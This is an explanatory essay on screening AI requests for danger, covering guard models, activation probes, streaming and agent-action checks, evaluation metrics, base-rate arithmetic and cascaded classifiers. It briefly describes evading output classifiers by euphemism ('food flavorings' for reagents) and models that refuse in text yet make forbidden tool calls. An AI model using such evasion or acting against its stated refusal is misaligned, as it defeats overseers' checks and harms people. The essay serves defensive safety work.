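# How well can the danger of an AI request be predicted before the output is seen?

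## What is predicted, and at what moment

Some people ask chatbots, image generators and AI agents for help with weapons, fraud or break-ins, so most of these services run software that estimates how dangerous a request is and then blocks it, reroutes it or lets it through. Much of this screening happens before the AI model has produced anything. An early score is an estimate of danger made before the model's output exists or an agent's planned action runs, and a late judgment is a verdict reached afterward. Early scores take little compute and can stop harm before it starts, while late judgments rest on more evidence. How much accuracy a service loses by judging early has to be measured, and it depends a good deal on what the score is meant to predict.

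The software is often a guard model, a classifier separate from the model that answers, which labels prompts, responses or actions as safe or unsafe. Many guard models are language models retrained on labelled examples. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 87,000 examples to give three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They needed the third label because the first two don't show whether the model refused. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a model may explain how or decline to assist with violence, and both responses are harmless although only the explanation is useful.

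### From the request to its consequences

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and instead discusses what the user can do about their own network, while another says "Sure!" and starts a list of steps. A service has several chances to judge the question between its arrival and any harm to the neighbour.

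The earliest prediction is made when only the prompt exists. A guard at this point has the user's words and perhaps the earlier conversation, but no information about what the model will write. It can still prevent any harmful output, and doing so takes little compute because the main model has not run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two such checks in a row. The first refuses some requests before they reach the image generator, and the second examines all input text and images. When some of Anthropic's safeguards flag a request, they hand it to a less capable model as a fallback instead of refusing it.

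The main model then processes the request, turning each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, at every layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models. The paper's probe turns the activations from one middle layer into a single score, and if the score is high enough, the service can step in before the model writes. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. These activations are specific to the model that is about to answer. *Undercurrent* (2026) points out that a text guard never has access to them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, patterns that indicate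 harm can appear in the activations of its model Claude before any response has formed.

The first words of a reply, such as "Sure!", can reveal a lot about the rest. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the hidden states just after the first token to try to forecast whether the whole response will be harmful. Streaming guards repeat the judgment throughout the response. In *FreoStream* (2026), the guard receives the request, the text so far and the newest token, and returns either "continue" or "block". Blocking prevents only the rest of the response, so a user who watches the words appear may already have read something harmful, unless the service holds back the opening until the first check. Voice services have a few more options. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* lists steering or interrupting the reply, playing a spoken safety message and, in higher-risk cases, ending the conversation.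 Because all these judgments fall between prediction before the output and review after it, it is useful to report how much of the output existed when each was made.

Once the output is complete, a guard can examine the request and the full reply together, and it often needs both. During Anthropic's adversarial testing, attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the reply looked harmless until a classifier received it alongside the request. A check this late can still prevent harm if it happens before the user sees the output. OpenAI checks each finished image at that point, though it has already paid to generate any image it blocks.

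An agent is a model that can click, run code, send messages or operate other software. A pre-execution check assesses an agent's proposed action before it runs. *MobileGrail* (2026) presents a guard for agents that operate phones. The guard receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed tap or gesture, a running record of the task and up to three earlier steps. It has no information about the next screen or what the app's servers will do. The model has already written out the proposed action, but the action has not happened yet, so the check counts as an early score, which is valuable where the action is hard to undo.

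Review can continue after a conversation ends. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse in past conversations, and suspends some accounts. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking a user's future requests after a confident finding of a violation, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes notifying the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. Reviewers have the most evidence at this stage, but they can prevent only later harm. Even then, the evidence is mostly a log of what people typed, and reviewers usually can't see what those people went on to do.

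### Four targets

A score can predict one kind of danger well and another poorly. Published work switches between four kinds of danger without always marking the change.

Prompt harmfulness is whether a request asks for something harmful, whichever model answers it, so the Wi-Fi question has the same label on every system. Response harmfulness is whether a particular model's reply is harmful, so the refusal and the list of steps get different labels even though they answer the same question. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, prompt labels and response labels agreed on only about half of all pairs.

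Judges that look at the same stage can still predict different things. Kramár and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both read the model's internal state. Kramár and colleagues train their probes to recognise harmful prompts, while Wang and colleagues train their detector on whether the finished response turned out harmful. The two papers' results therefore measure different things, despite the similar methods.

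OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows why the choice of prediction target matters in practice. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 hostile prompts through two modes of its image service and measured what share of the rule-breaking images the prompt filter alone would have caught. The share was 77.2% of 685 images in the standard mode and 47.8% of 464 in the "thinking" mode, where OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough bad images. The thinking mode by itself turns many hostile requests into harmless pictures, and the bad images that remained probably came from less blatant requests. If so, how well a prompt filter catches harmful responses depends partly on the model behind it.

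A third target of prediction is harm from an action. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools, such as ones that place trades or retrieve patient records. They used 20 fixed rules about the tool and its inputs to define an unsafe call. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Some of this gap may come from phrasing, because the versions with tools named the tools explicitly. But *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents cases in which a model refused in its text and carried out the forbidden action through a tool call in the same interaction. A guard that scored only the text would have passed these cases. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which harmless instructions lead computer-operating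 agents to take harmful actions.

The fourth target is harm that later occurs in the world. Someone given steps for getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi may never try them, the steps may not work, or the neighbour may have asked for help with a lost password. Benchmarks of prompts and responses do not measure any of this. The closest developers usually come is asking experts how much harm an output could do. OpenAI, for example, had a bioweapons expert examine images its model had made, and the expert found a limited number accurate enough that they might help a novice. Such a review gives a better-informed judgment of the output, but it is still a forecast of real-world harm.

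### When, and by whom

All the evidence on early scores raises the questions of when the judgment is made and who or what makes it. Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts of a case informally, and mechanical (or actuarial, or statistical) when a fixed rule or formula combines them. A guard model with a fixed cut-off makes mechanical predictions, even though its formula is too long to write on a page.

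Either a person or a classifier can judge a request, before or after the model answers it. For example, a moderator can read requests beforehand, and a classifier can review transcripts a week later. A study that gives a psychiatrist and a formula the same file therefore tests only which of them judges better. Running the same classifier with and without the model's reply tests the effect of timing instead.

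Mishra and colleagues test the effect of who judges and the effect of when they judge in separate parts of one paper. They had two people and an AI judge label the same 1,050 finished exchanges, all with the complete response. The two people agreed with each other on 92.6% of them, and the AI judge agreed with the first person on 95.4%. In another experiment, they gave the same classifiers the prompt alone and then the prompt with the response. A comparison that changes both the judge and the moment cannot separate the two effects. If a company finds that its human reviewers, reading full transcripts, do better than its automatic prompt filter, the advantage might come from the humans or from the transcripts.

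### Measuring a score

Most guards and probes produce a number, and the service picks a threshold, the score above which it blocks a case, reroutes it or sends it for review. Every case then falls into one of four boxes. The best classifier that Mishra and colleagues tested was a version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard, which they retrained and gave both prompt and response. The rates they report for it work out to these counts:

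| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 218 | 31 | 249 |
| Harmless response | 73 | 6,676 | 6,749 |
| Total | 291 | 6,707 | 6,998 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, here 249 of 6,998, or 3.6%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags, 218 of 249, or 87.6%. The miss rate is the remaining 12.4%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, 73 of 6,749, or 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous, 218 of 291, or 74.9%. The same 73 mistakes make up 1.1% of harmless cases but 25.1% of flagged cases, and the size of that gap depends on the base rate.

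Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.5% in this table, but a rule that never flags anything would score 96.4%. Weather forecasters argued about the same problem in the nineteenth century. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how J. P. Finley, who ran an experimental tornado forecasting programme in the United States, published success rates above 95% in 1884. A critic, Gilbert, replied that year that a forecaster who always wrote "no tornado" would have scored above 98%. Finley's forecasts did have some skill, but accuracy was a poor way to show it. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, calculates that they were a 36% improvement on chance.

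Accuracy can also hide differences between AI safety classifiers when harmful cases are rare. In one test by Wang and colleagues, two detectors both reached 98.94% accuracy, but their F1 scores were 49.73 and 83.06. (F1 combines precision and recall, and here it appears to be averaged over the harmful and harmless classes.) A test set of 94 responses with only one harmful response would produce exactly these scores if the first detector missed it and the second caught it but raised one false alarm. In that case, accuracy hid a real difference, and the 33-point gap in F1 depended on a single harmful response. When dangers are rare, it helps to know how many dangerous cases a test contained before comparing detectors' scores.

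Choosing a threshold means trading misses against false alarms. A lower one in the table above would catch some of the 31 misses but add to the 73 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by penalising false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, whereas Mishra and colleagues maximised F1, so their recall figures would not be comparable even on identical data. The choice also depends on what happens to flagged cases. Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms from its lightweight first classifier because it sends flagged exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them.

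To compare classifiers without settling on a threshold, researchers slide it from the strictest setting to the loosest and plot precision against recall. The area under that curve is the AUPRC. If P(r) is the precision at recall r, then

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr$$

A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, and random scores give roughly the base rate, which is 0.036 here. The retrained Llama Guard reached 0.885. An AUPRC from a test set where half the cases are harmful therefore cannot be compared directly with one from a set where 3.6% are. The main alternative is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not change with the base rate alone, and it can be high even when most flags are false. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on industrial fault detection, gives the usual view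 that AUPRC is especially informative when the cases of interest are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that AUPRC is generally better than AUROC in such cases. They show that AUPRC can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where positive cases are common, which for a safety filter could mean favouring the topics where harmful requests are already frequent.

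None of these measures tests calibration, which is how closely scores match the actual frequency of danger. Among cases scored at 0.8, about 80% should turn out dangerous. A classifier can rank every case correctly and still be badly calibrated. This matters little if the service only needs a cut-off, but a lot if it wants to weigh the chance of harm against the downside of refusing. The usual test groups verdicts by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) used this test and found average gaps above 10% even for two of the better guard models of the time. Several of the models it tested gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

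## What probability theory says about judging early

Three quarters of the flags in the table above were correct, in a test where 3.6% of the responses were harmful. Harmful responses are probably far rarer in the everyday traffic of a large service. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as harmful responses become rarer, even if the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

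### Rare dangers and false alarms

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of N requests, Nb are dangerous, and the classifier flags Nbr of them. It also flags N(1 − b)f of the harmless ones. Precision then depends only on the three rates, because N cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of a flag given danger into the probability of danger given a flag.

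If a service receives one million requests, 100 of them dangerous, an early classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it also flags about 4,000 harmless requests, so its precision is 95 out of 4,095, or about 2%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% reduces the harmless requests flagged to about 500 and raises precision to about 16%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Perfect recall would raise the first classifier's precision only from 2.3% to 2.4%. The retrained Llama Guard from the table would have a precision of 0.8% in this traffic if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

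Most people find this hard to work out from percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) cites repeated findings that most physicians cannot calculate the chance of disease after a positive test. In its example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of women without cancer. A woman who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of having cancer. The calculation is easier with counts of people, or of requests, than with percentages.

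Psychologists met the problem in the 1950s, when they were using questionnaires to sort patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could check this for most published tests because, they complained, researchers almost never reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed colleagues confusing the probability that someone who has a disorder shows a sign with the probability that someone who shows the sign has the disorder.

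Vrieze's lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (2016) give figures for one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested are true cases, one cut-off score classifies 82% of people correctly, more than the 55% that calling everyone a non-case would get right. When only 16% are true cases, the same cut-off classifies 74% correctly, fewer than the 84% that calling everyone a non-case would get right.

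Both imaginary classifiers above fail Meehl and Rosen's test. A service that never flagged anything would make 100 mistakes in a million requests, while the better classifier would make 505. Flagging produces more correct verdicts than never flagging only when precision is above 50%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the paper's example, a small installation logs a million audit records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. Missing intrusions had less effect. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000,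 catching only 70% of intrusions lowered the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do. A security officer could probably investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that one who kept finding nothing would soon ignore them all. Axelsson based this on studies of plant control rooms because nobody had tested it in computer security.

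The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose a guard checks each of an agent's actions, with a false positive rate of 0.4% per action. If its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks that take 50 actions. Very low rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

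### How sure a service must be before it blocks

Meehl and Rosen's comparison counts all mistakes equally, but helping someone make a weapon is much worse than refusing a homework question. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general method for decisions of this kind, which is to choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_block, and allowing the request has an expected cost of pC_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

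$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a harmful request and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the threshold for blocking is a 50% chance of harm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%, so it can be rational to block a request that is almost certainly harmless.

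Banks face a milder version of this choice. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, a service that can tell what kind of harm a request might lead to should refuse at a much lower probability of harm for nerve agents than for pirated films.

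A score with low precision can therefore still be worth using. Suppose a wrongful block does one unit of harm and a miss does 10,000. Without screening, the 100 dangerous requests do a million units of harm. With the weaker classifier, whose flags are right 2% of the time, the five misses do 50,000 units and the 4,000 wrongful blocks do 4,000, so total harm falls by about 95%, to 54,000. But if a miss does only ten units of harm, the total is 1,000 without screening and 4,050 with the same classifier, so the service would be better off without it. The classifier reduces total harm only if a miss does more than about 42 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

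At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, however, blocking all million requests would cause a loss of 999,900 units, slightly less than allowing them all. Anyone who accepted that ratio and couldn't tell requests apart would have about as much reason to close the service as to run it.

Precision is also an average over all flags, whereas the rule for blocking applies to each request. Suppose the better classifier's operator lowers its threshold, so that it catches two of the five dangerous requests it had missed but also wrongly blocks 3,500 more harmless ones. Overall precision is still about 2%, but only two of the 3,502 new flags are correct. The change is worth making only if a miss does more than 1,750 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

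The rule requires a true probability, which a guard model's score often isn't. Many developers train guards on data with a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic contains. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 90%, even if perfectly calibrated on that data, would correspond to a probability of only about 0.09% in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which assumes that both harmful and harmless requests look the same in training as in real traffic. The corrected figure is far below 50% but still nine times the 0.01% threshold.

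The losses from wrong decisions are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Vrieze considers whether to hospitalise a patient with a 1% risk of suicide, using made-up losses. If a suicide counts as 225 and a needless hospital stay as 100, the expected loss is 2.25 without hospital and 99 with it. If they count as 1,000 and 1, the expected loss is 10 without hospital and 0.99 with it, so hospitalising becomes the better choice even though the patient's risk is the same. Vrieze then asks whose losses should count, and how anyone would measure and weigh them. AI developers have the same difficulty, but they can also change how much harm a mistake does. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model harms an innocent user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging as long as the fallback prevents most of the harm from dangerous requests.

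### Good's argument for waiting

So far the arithmetic applies to any classifier, whenever it makes its judgment. The classic argument for waiting is a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why people should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reviews the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a playing card lies face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13, but that chance changes if a mark on its back turns out to be more common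 on some cards than on others.

In the screening case, the decision-maker has to choose an action a, to block or to allow, and the free evidence is the model's output e. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of an action once the output is known. Someone who decides early has to choose one action for every output the model might produce, and the best they can do is

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\, EU(a \mid e)$$

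Someone who waits can choose the best action for each output separately, and expects

$$\sum_e P(e)\, \max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the late decider could always pick the early decider's action for every output and do equally well. The late decider would choose a different action only when it does better.

Suppose a request has a 30% chance of a harmful answer, and that a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. Blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 10%, so an early decider blocks, with an expected loss of 0.7. Someone who waits for the output and can recognise harmful answers perfectly has no loss. But if the output is weaker evidence and only moves the probability to 20% or 60%, the late decider blocks either way and gains nothing from waiting, because, as Torsell notes, evidence is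 worth something only if it could change the choice.

Good's argument compares a decision made with some evidence to one made with that same evidence and more, so it applies here only if whoever judges the response also has the prompt. A classifier that is given only the response gains one piece of evidence but loses another, and the proof doesn't show that this is an improvement.

The value of waiting for the response also depends on whether the request or the response is being judged. A language model produces its response from the prompt and chance, so an ideal judge who has the whole prompt learns nothing more from the response about whether the request was harmful, unless the model used information the judge lacked, such as a search result. A real guard may still learn something if, for example, it can't decode a cipher in the prompt but the model's plain English reply reveals what the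 user asked for. When the harmfulness of the response is being judged, waiting can help even an ideal judge, who cannot always know beforehand what the model will write.

### When an early score can win

An early score can do better than a late judgment only if one of Good's conditions fails. To see roughly how large the failure has to be, suppose the imaginary service's late judge has 98% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It misses two dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. If a miss again counts as 10,000 units, the total loss is 21,000, which is 33,000 less than the total for the weaker early score.

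If the service holds back every answer until the late judge has finished, a million users wait, nearly all of them needlessly. The saving of 33,000 units comes to 0.033 per request. The late judge is therefore worth waiting for only if the combined burden of the delay and the extra computing is less, per request, than about a thirtieth of the harm of a wrongful block. The money spent generating answers matters less, because the service wastes it only on answers that it then blocks.

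The harm may also happen before the verdict. If the late judge catches 98 dangerous cases but some fraction of the harm in each has already occurred, waiting loses its advantage once that fraction passes about 3.4%. This could easily happen when a user reads an answer as it appears, or when an agent deletes files before anyone checks the command. For an agent, running the command can be the only sure way to learn what it does. Good's proof assumes that getting the evidence leaves the value of the options unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz, 2021) describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but learning it makes the novel less worth reading.

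The late judge may also be worse than the early one. Good's decider updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem and always picks the best option, but a real service might compare a well-tested classifier with a tired person reading transcripts. Vrieze warns that more information is not always better, "especially when you're a human judge." In the example, if the late judge's recall fell from 98% to 90%, its total loss would rise to 101,000 units, nearly twice the early score's, even though it wrongly blocked only a quarter as many people.

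Finally, the output may mislead the judge, as in the reply that called chemical reagents "food flavorings". An ideal judge would allow for such tricks and could always judge from the prompt alone, so misleading text would never make it worse off on average. A classifier trained on honest replies might lack this protection. An attacker who knows that a service relies on late judgments can also choose requests whose answers will look innocent, so the policy of checking outputs affects which outputs there are to check. Schwarz describes a formal counterpart in which a reliable predictor fills two boxes with money according to whether it predicts that the chooser will look out of a window first. Looking reveals how the predictor filled the boxes, but the arrangement for people who look is less valuable.

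Good's proof also assumes that the decider assigns an exact probability to everything. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, such as someone who can say only that a risk lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Estimates of rare catastrophic misuse are likely to be this imprecise. How much this matters in practice is unclear, and the more ordinary failures above seem more likely to determine whether an early score does better than a later one.

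### The ceiling set by chance

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. This limits how accurately any score can predict a response's harmfulness from the prompt.

Suppose that 10% of requests each have a 30% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have no chance of one. Of a million requests, 100,000 are risky and 30,000 will get harmful answers. The best possible early score gives every risky request 0.3 and every other request 0. To catch every harmful answer, the service has to flag all 100,000 risky requests, 70,000 of which would have received harmless answers, so its precision is 30%. Flagging only half of the risky requests would halve the recall and leave precision at 30%, because no one can tell from the prompts which ones will get harmful answers.

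This score is perfectly calibrated and uses all the information available before the output. Its AUPRC is still only 0.30, while its AUROC is about 0.96. A researcher who looked only at the AUPRC might conclude that the classifier was poor and try in vain to improve it. If the same 30,000 harmful answers had come from 30,000 requests that always produced harm, a perfect early score would have reached 100% precision. To know how much an early score can improve, researchers need to run the same prompts several times and measure how much the answers vary.

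The ceiling on precision rises as the output appears. Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 replies to risky requests open with "Sure!", and 27,000 of those are harmful. The other 70,000 include the remaining 3,000 harmful replies. A guard that waits for the first word and flags "Sure!" has 90% precision and 90% recall. No judge working from the prompts alone could match that precision.

Low precision of this kind can be a weak reason not to block. If the dangerous requests come from people who want the harmful answer, many will try again after a refusal. If a prompt has a 30% success rate, someone who sends it ten times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming the attempts are independent. Most of the 70,000 "false" alarms would then be attempts that happened to fail, and they would count as correct flags if the goal were to predict whether the prompt is harmful.

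### Combining two classifiers

A service can run a classifier that uses little compute on every request and send only the flagged cases to one that uses more, as some deployed systems do. Suppose the first classifier is the weaker early score from before, with 95% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate, and the second is the late judge, with 98% and 0.1%. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so a request that one misclassifies is no more likely than any other of its kind to be misclassified by the other.

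| | Dangerous requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| Costly classifier alone | 98 | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| Block only if both flag | 93.1 | 4 | 96% |
| Block if either flags | 99.9 | 4,996 | 2.0% |

When the cheap classifier escalates cases, the service blocks only what both classifiers flag. Their false positive rates multiply, to 0.0004%, but a miss by either one lets a dangerous request through. Of every 100 dangerous requests, the cheap classifier misses five, and the costly one misses 1.9 of the 95 it receives. Improving the costly classifier can't recover the five it never receives. If either classifier can block a request by itself, a dangerous request gets through only when both miss it, but the rate of wrongful blocks is nearly the sum of the two false positive rates.

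Escalation saves a lot of computing because the second classifier, which uses more computing per request, examines only about 4,100 of the million requests. If it uses 100 times as much per request as the first, it adds about 41% to the computing the first one uses, whereas running it on every request would add 10,000%. The first classifier can also be allowed more false alarms, since it no longer refuses requests itself. If a lower threshold gave it 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the pair would catch 97 dangerous requests instead of 93. The second classifier would then have to examine about 50,000 requests and would use five times as much computing as the first.

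If the more compute-intensive classifier also sees the output, escalation avoids the limit that chance places on early prediction. In the earlier example, a perfect early score could escalate the 100,000 risky requests, and a perfect late classifier could block the 30,000 harmful answers among them without examining the other 900,000 requests.

Assuming that two tests make independent errors can overstate how much the second test adds. According to *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* (2018), the results of imperfect tests are generally correlated even among people who all have the disorder, or all lack it. Vrieze calculates the effect of adding a second test in a clinic where a quarter of patients have a disease. One positive result raises the probability of disease to 74%, and a positive result on an independent second test raises it to 98%. If the second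 test always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 74%.

Two safety classifiers are likely to share some errors, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Both might wrongly flag a toxicology student's questions about poisons. Suppose the second classifier would raise 1,000 false alarms if it saw every request, and 800 of them fall on the 4,000 harmless requests that the first classifier also flags. The second classifier's overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but its rate on the harmless requests escalated to it is 20%. The pair wrongly blocks 800 requests, instead of the 4 expected if their errors were independent, and precision falls from 96% to about 10%.

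Correlated misses help an escalating pair but harm a pair in which either classifier can block. Suppose the two dangerous requests in every 100 that the costly classifier misses are among the five that the cheap one misses. The escalating pair then catches 95 instead of 93.1, because the costly classifier misses none of the dangerous requests it receives. If either classifier can block, the pair misses two dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one in 1,000, so a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of 20. To find the real error rates, the developer has to test both classifiers on the same requests and count the mistakes they share.

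## What studies of human and statistical prediction show

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared two ways of judging the same cases, usually an expert's judgment and a formula. The formula has nearly always done at least as well. These results support only part of the argument for screening AI requests automatically, because neither the expert nor the formula had information about how a case had turned out.

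### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, who wrote the paper on base rates with Rosen, asked in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether an expert who thinks over the facts of a case predicts its outcome better than a fixed rule does. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists the kinds of decision Meehl had in mind, such as whom a law school should admit, whether to release a prisoner on parole and whether to hospitalise a depressed patient. Each decision involves a file of facts and a short list of possible outcomes. Meehl was comparing only ways of combining the facts, so a formula could include a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn, and an expert could interpret a test score by intuition.

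A fair comparison of experts and formulas requires both to predict the same cases from the same information. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, left out studies in which the experts and the formula were tested on different people, because one group might have been easier to predict. They also left out comparisons in which only the experts could decline to answer, since experts might skip the hardest cases. They accepted studies in which one side had all the other's information and more. In practice the experts always had the extra information, so it could explain why experts did better in a study but not why a formula did. An AI company would break the first rule if it compared its prompt filter on all requests with human reviewers who saw only the flagged ones, which are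 probably harder to judge.

The earliest study that Grove and Meehl know of is from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men paroled from Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists judged the same population. According to the extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. Recht, who puts the cut-off at ten favourable facts, reports that the count was right 86% of the time for success and 51% for failure. On either set of figures, the count did well for such a simple method. The psychiatrists also left an unknown number of men as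 "doubtful" instead of predicting success or failure.

In a study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted students' grades no better than an equation did, even though they had much more information. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation fitted to an earlier group. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had those two numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form, an interviewer's notes and their own interview with each student. The correlation between predicted and actual grades for women was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation, and for men it was 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl treated the two methods as equally good in this study, but Grove and Meehl later counted the difference for men as significant.

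Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies of this kind. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate, and Grove and Meehl later concluded that the exception was really a tie. In 1954, Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and some gave little information about how skilled the experts were.

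### What the large reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinical predictions in 6% to 16%.

Grove and Meehl report that the studies contained 617 separate comparisons. The reviewers took the median difference from each study so that studies with many comparisons wouldn't dominate. They counted a method as clearly better if its advantage was at least as large as being right 60% rather than 50% of the time. The predictions ranged from cancer recovery to business failures and football games. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The reviewers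 had hoped to find areas where experts should be left to decide, but the eight studies in which experts clearly did better had nothing obvious in common. They thought the most likely explanations for those eight results were chance and the experts' extra information.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second large review in 2006, covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives the advantage for predicting violence or crime as 17%. The two reviews divide up their evidence similarly:

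| | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 studies, as counted by Grove and Meehl | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, as given by Recht | 52% | 38% | 10% |

So the formula only tied in a large share of cases. Grove and Meehl count ties in its favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

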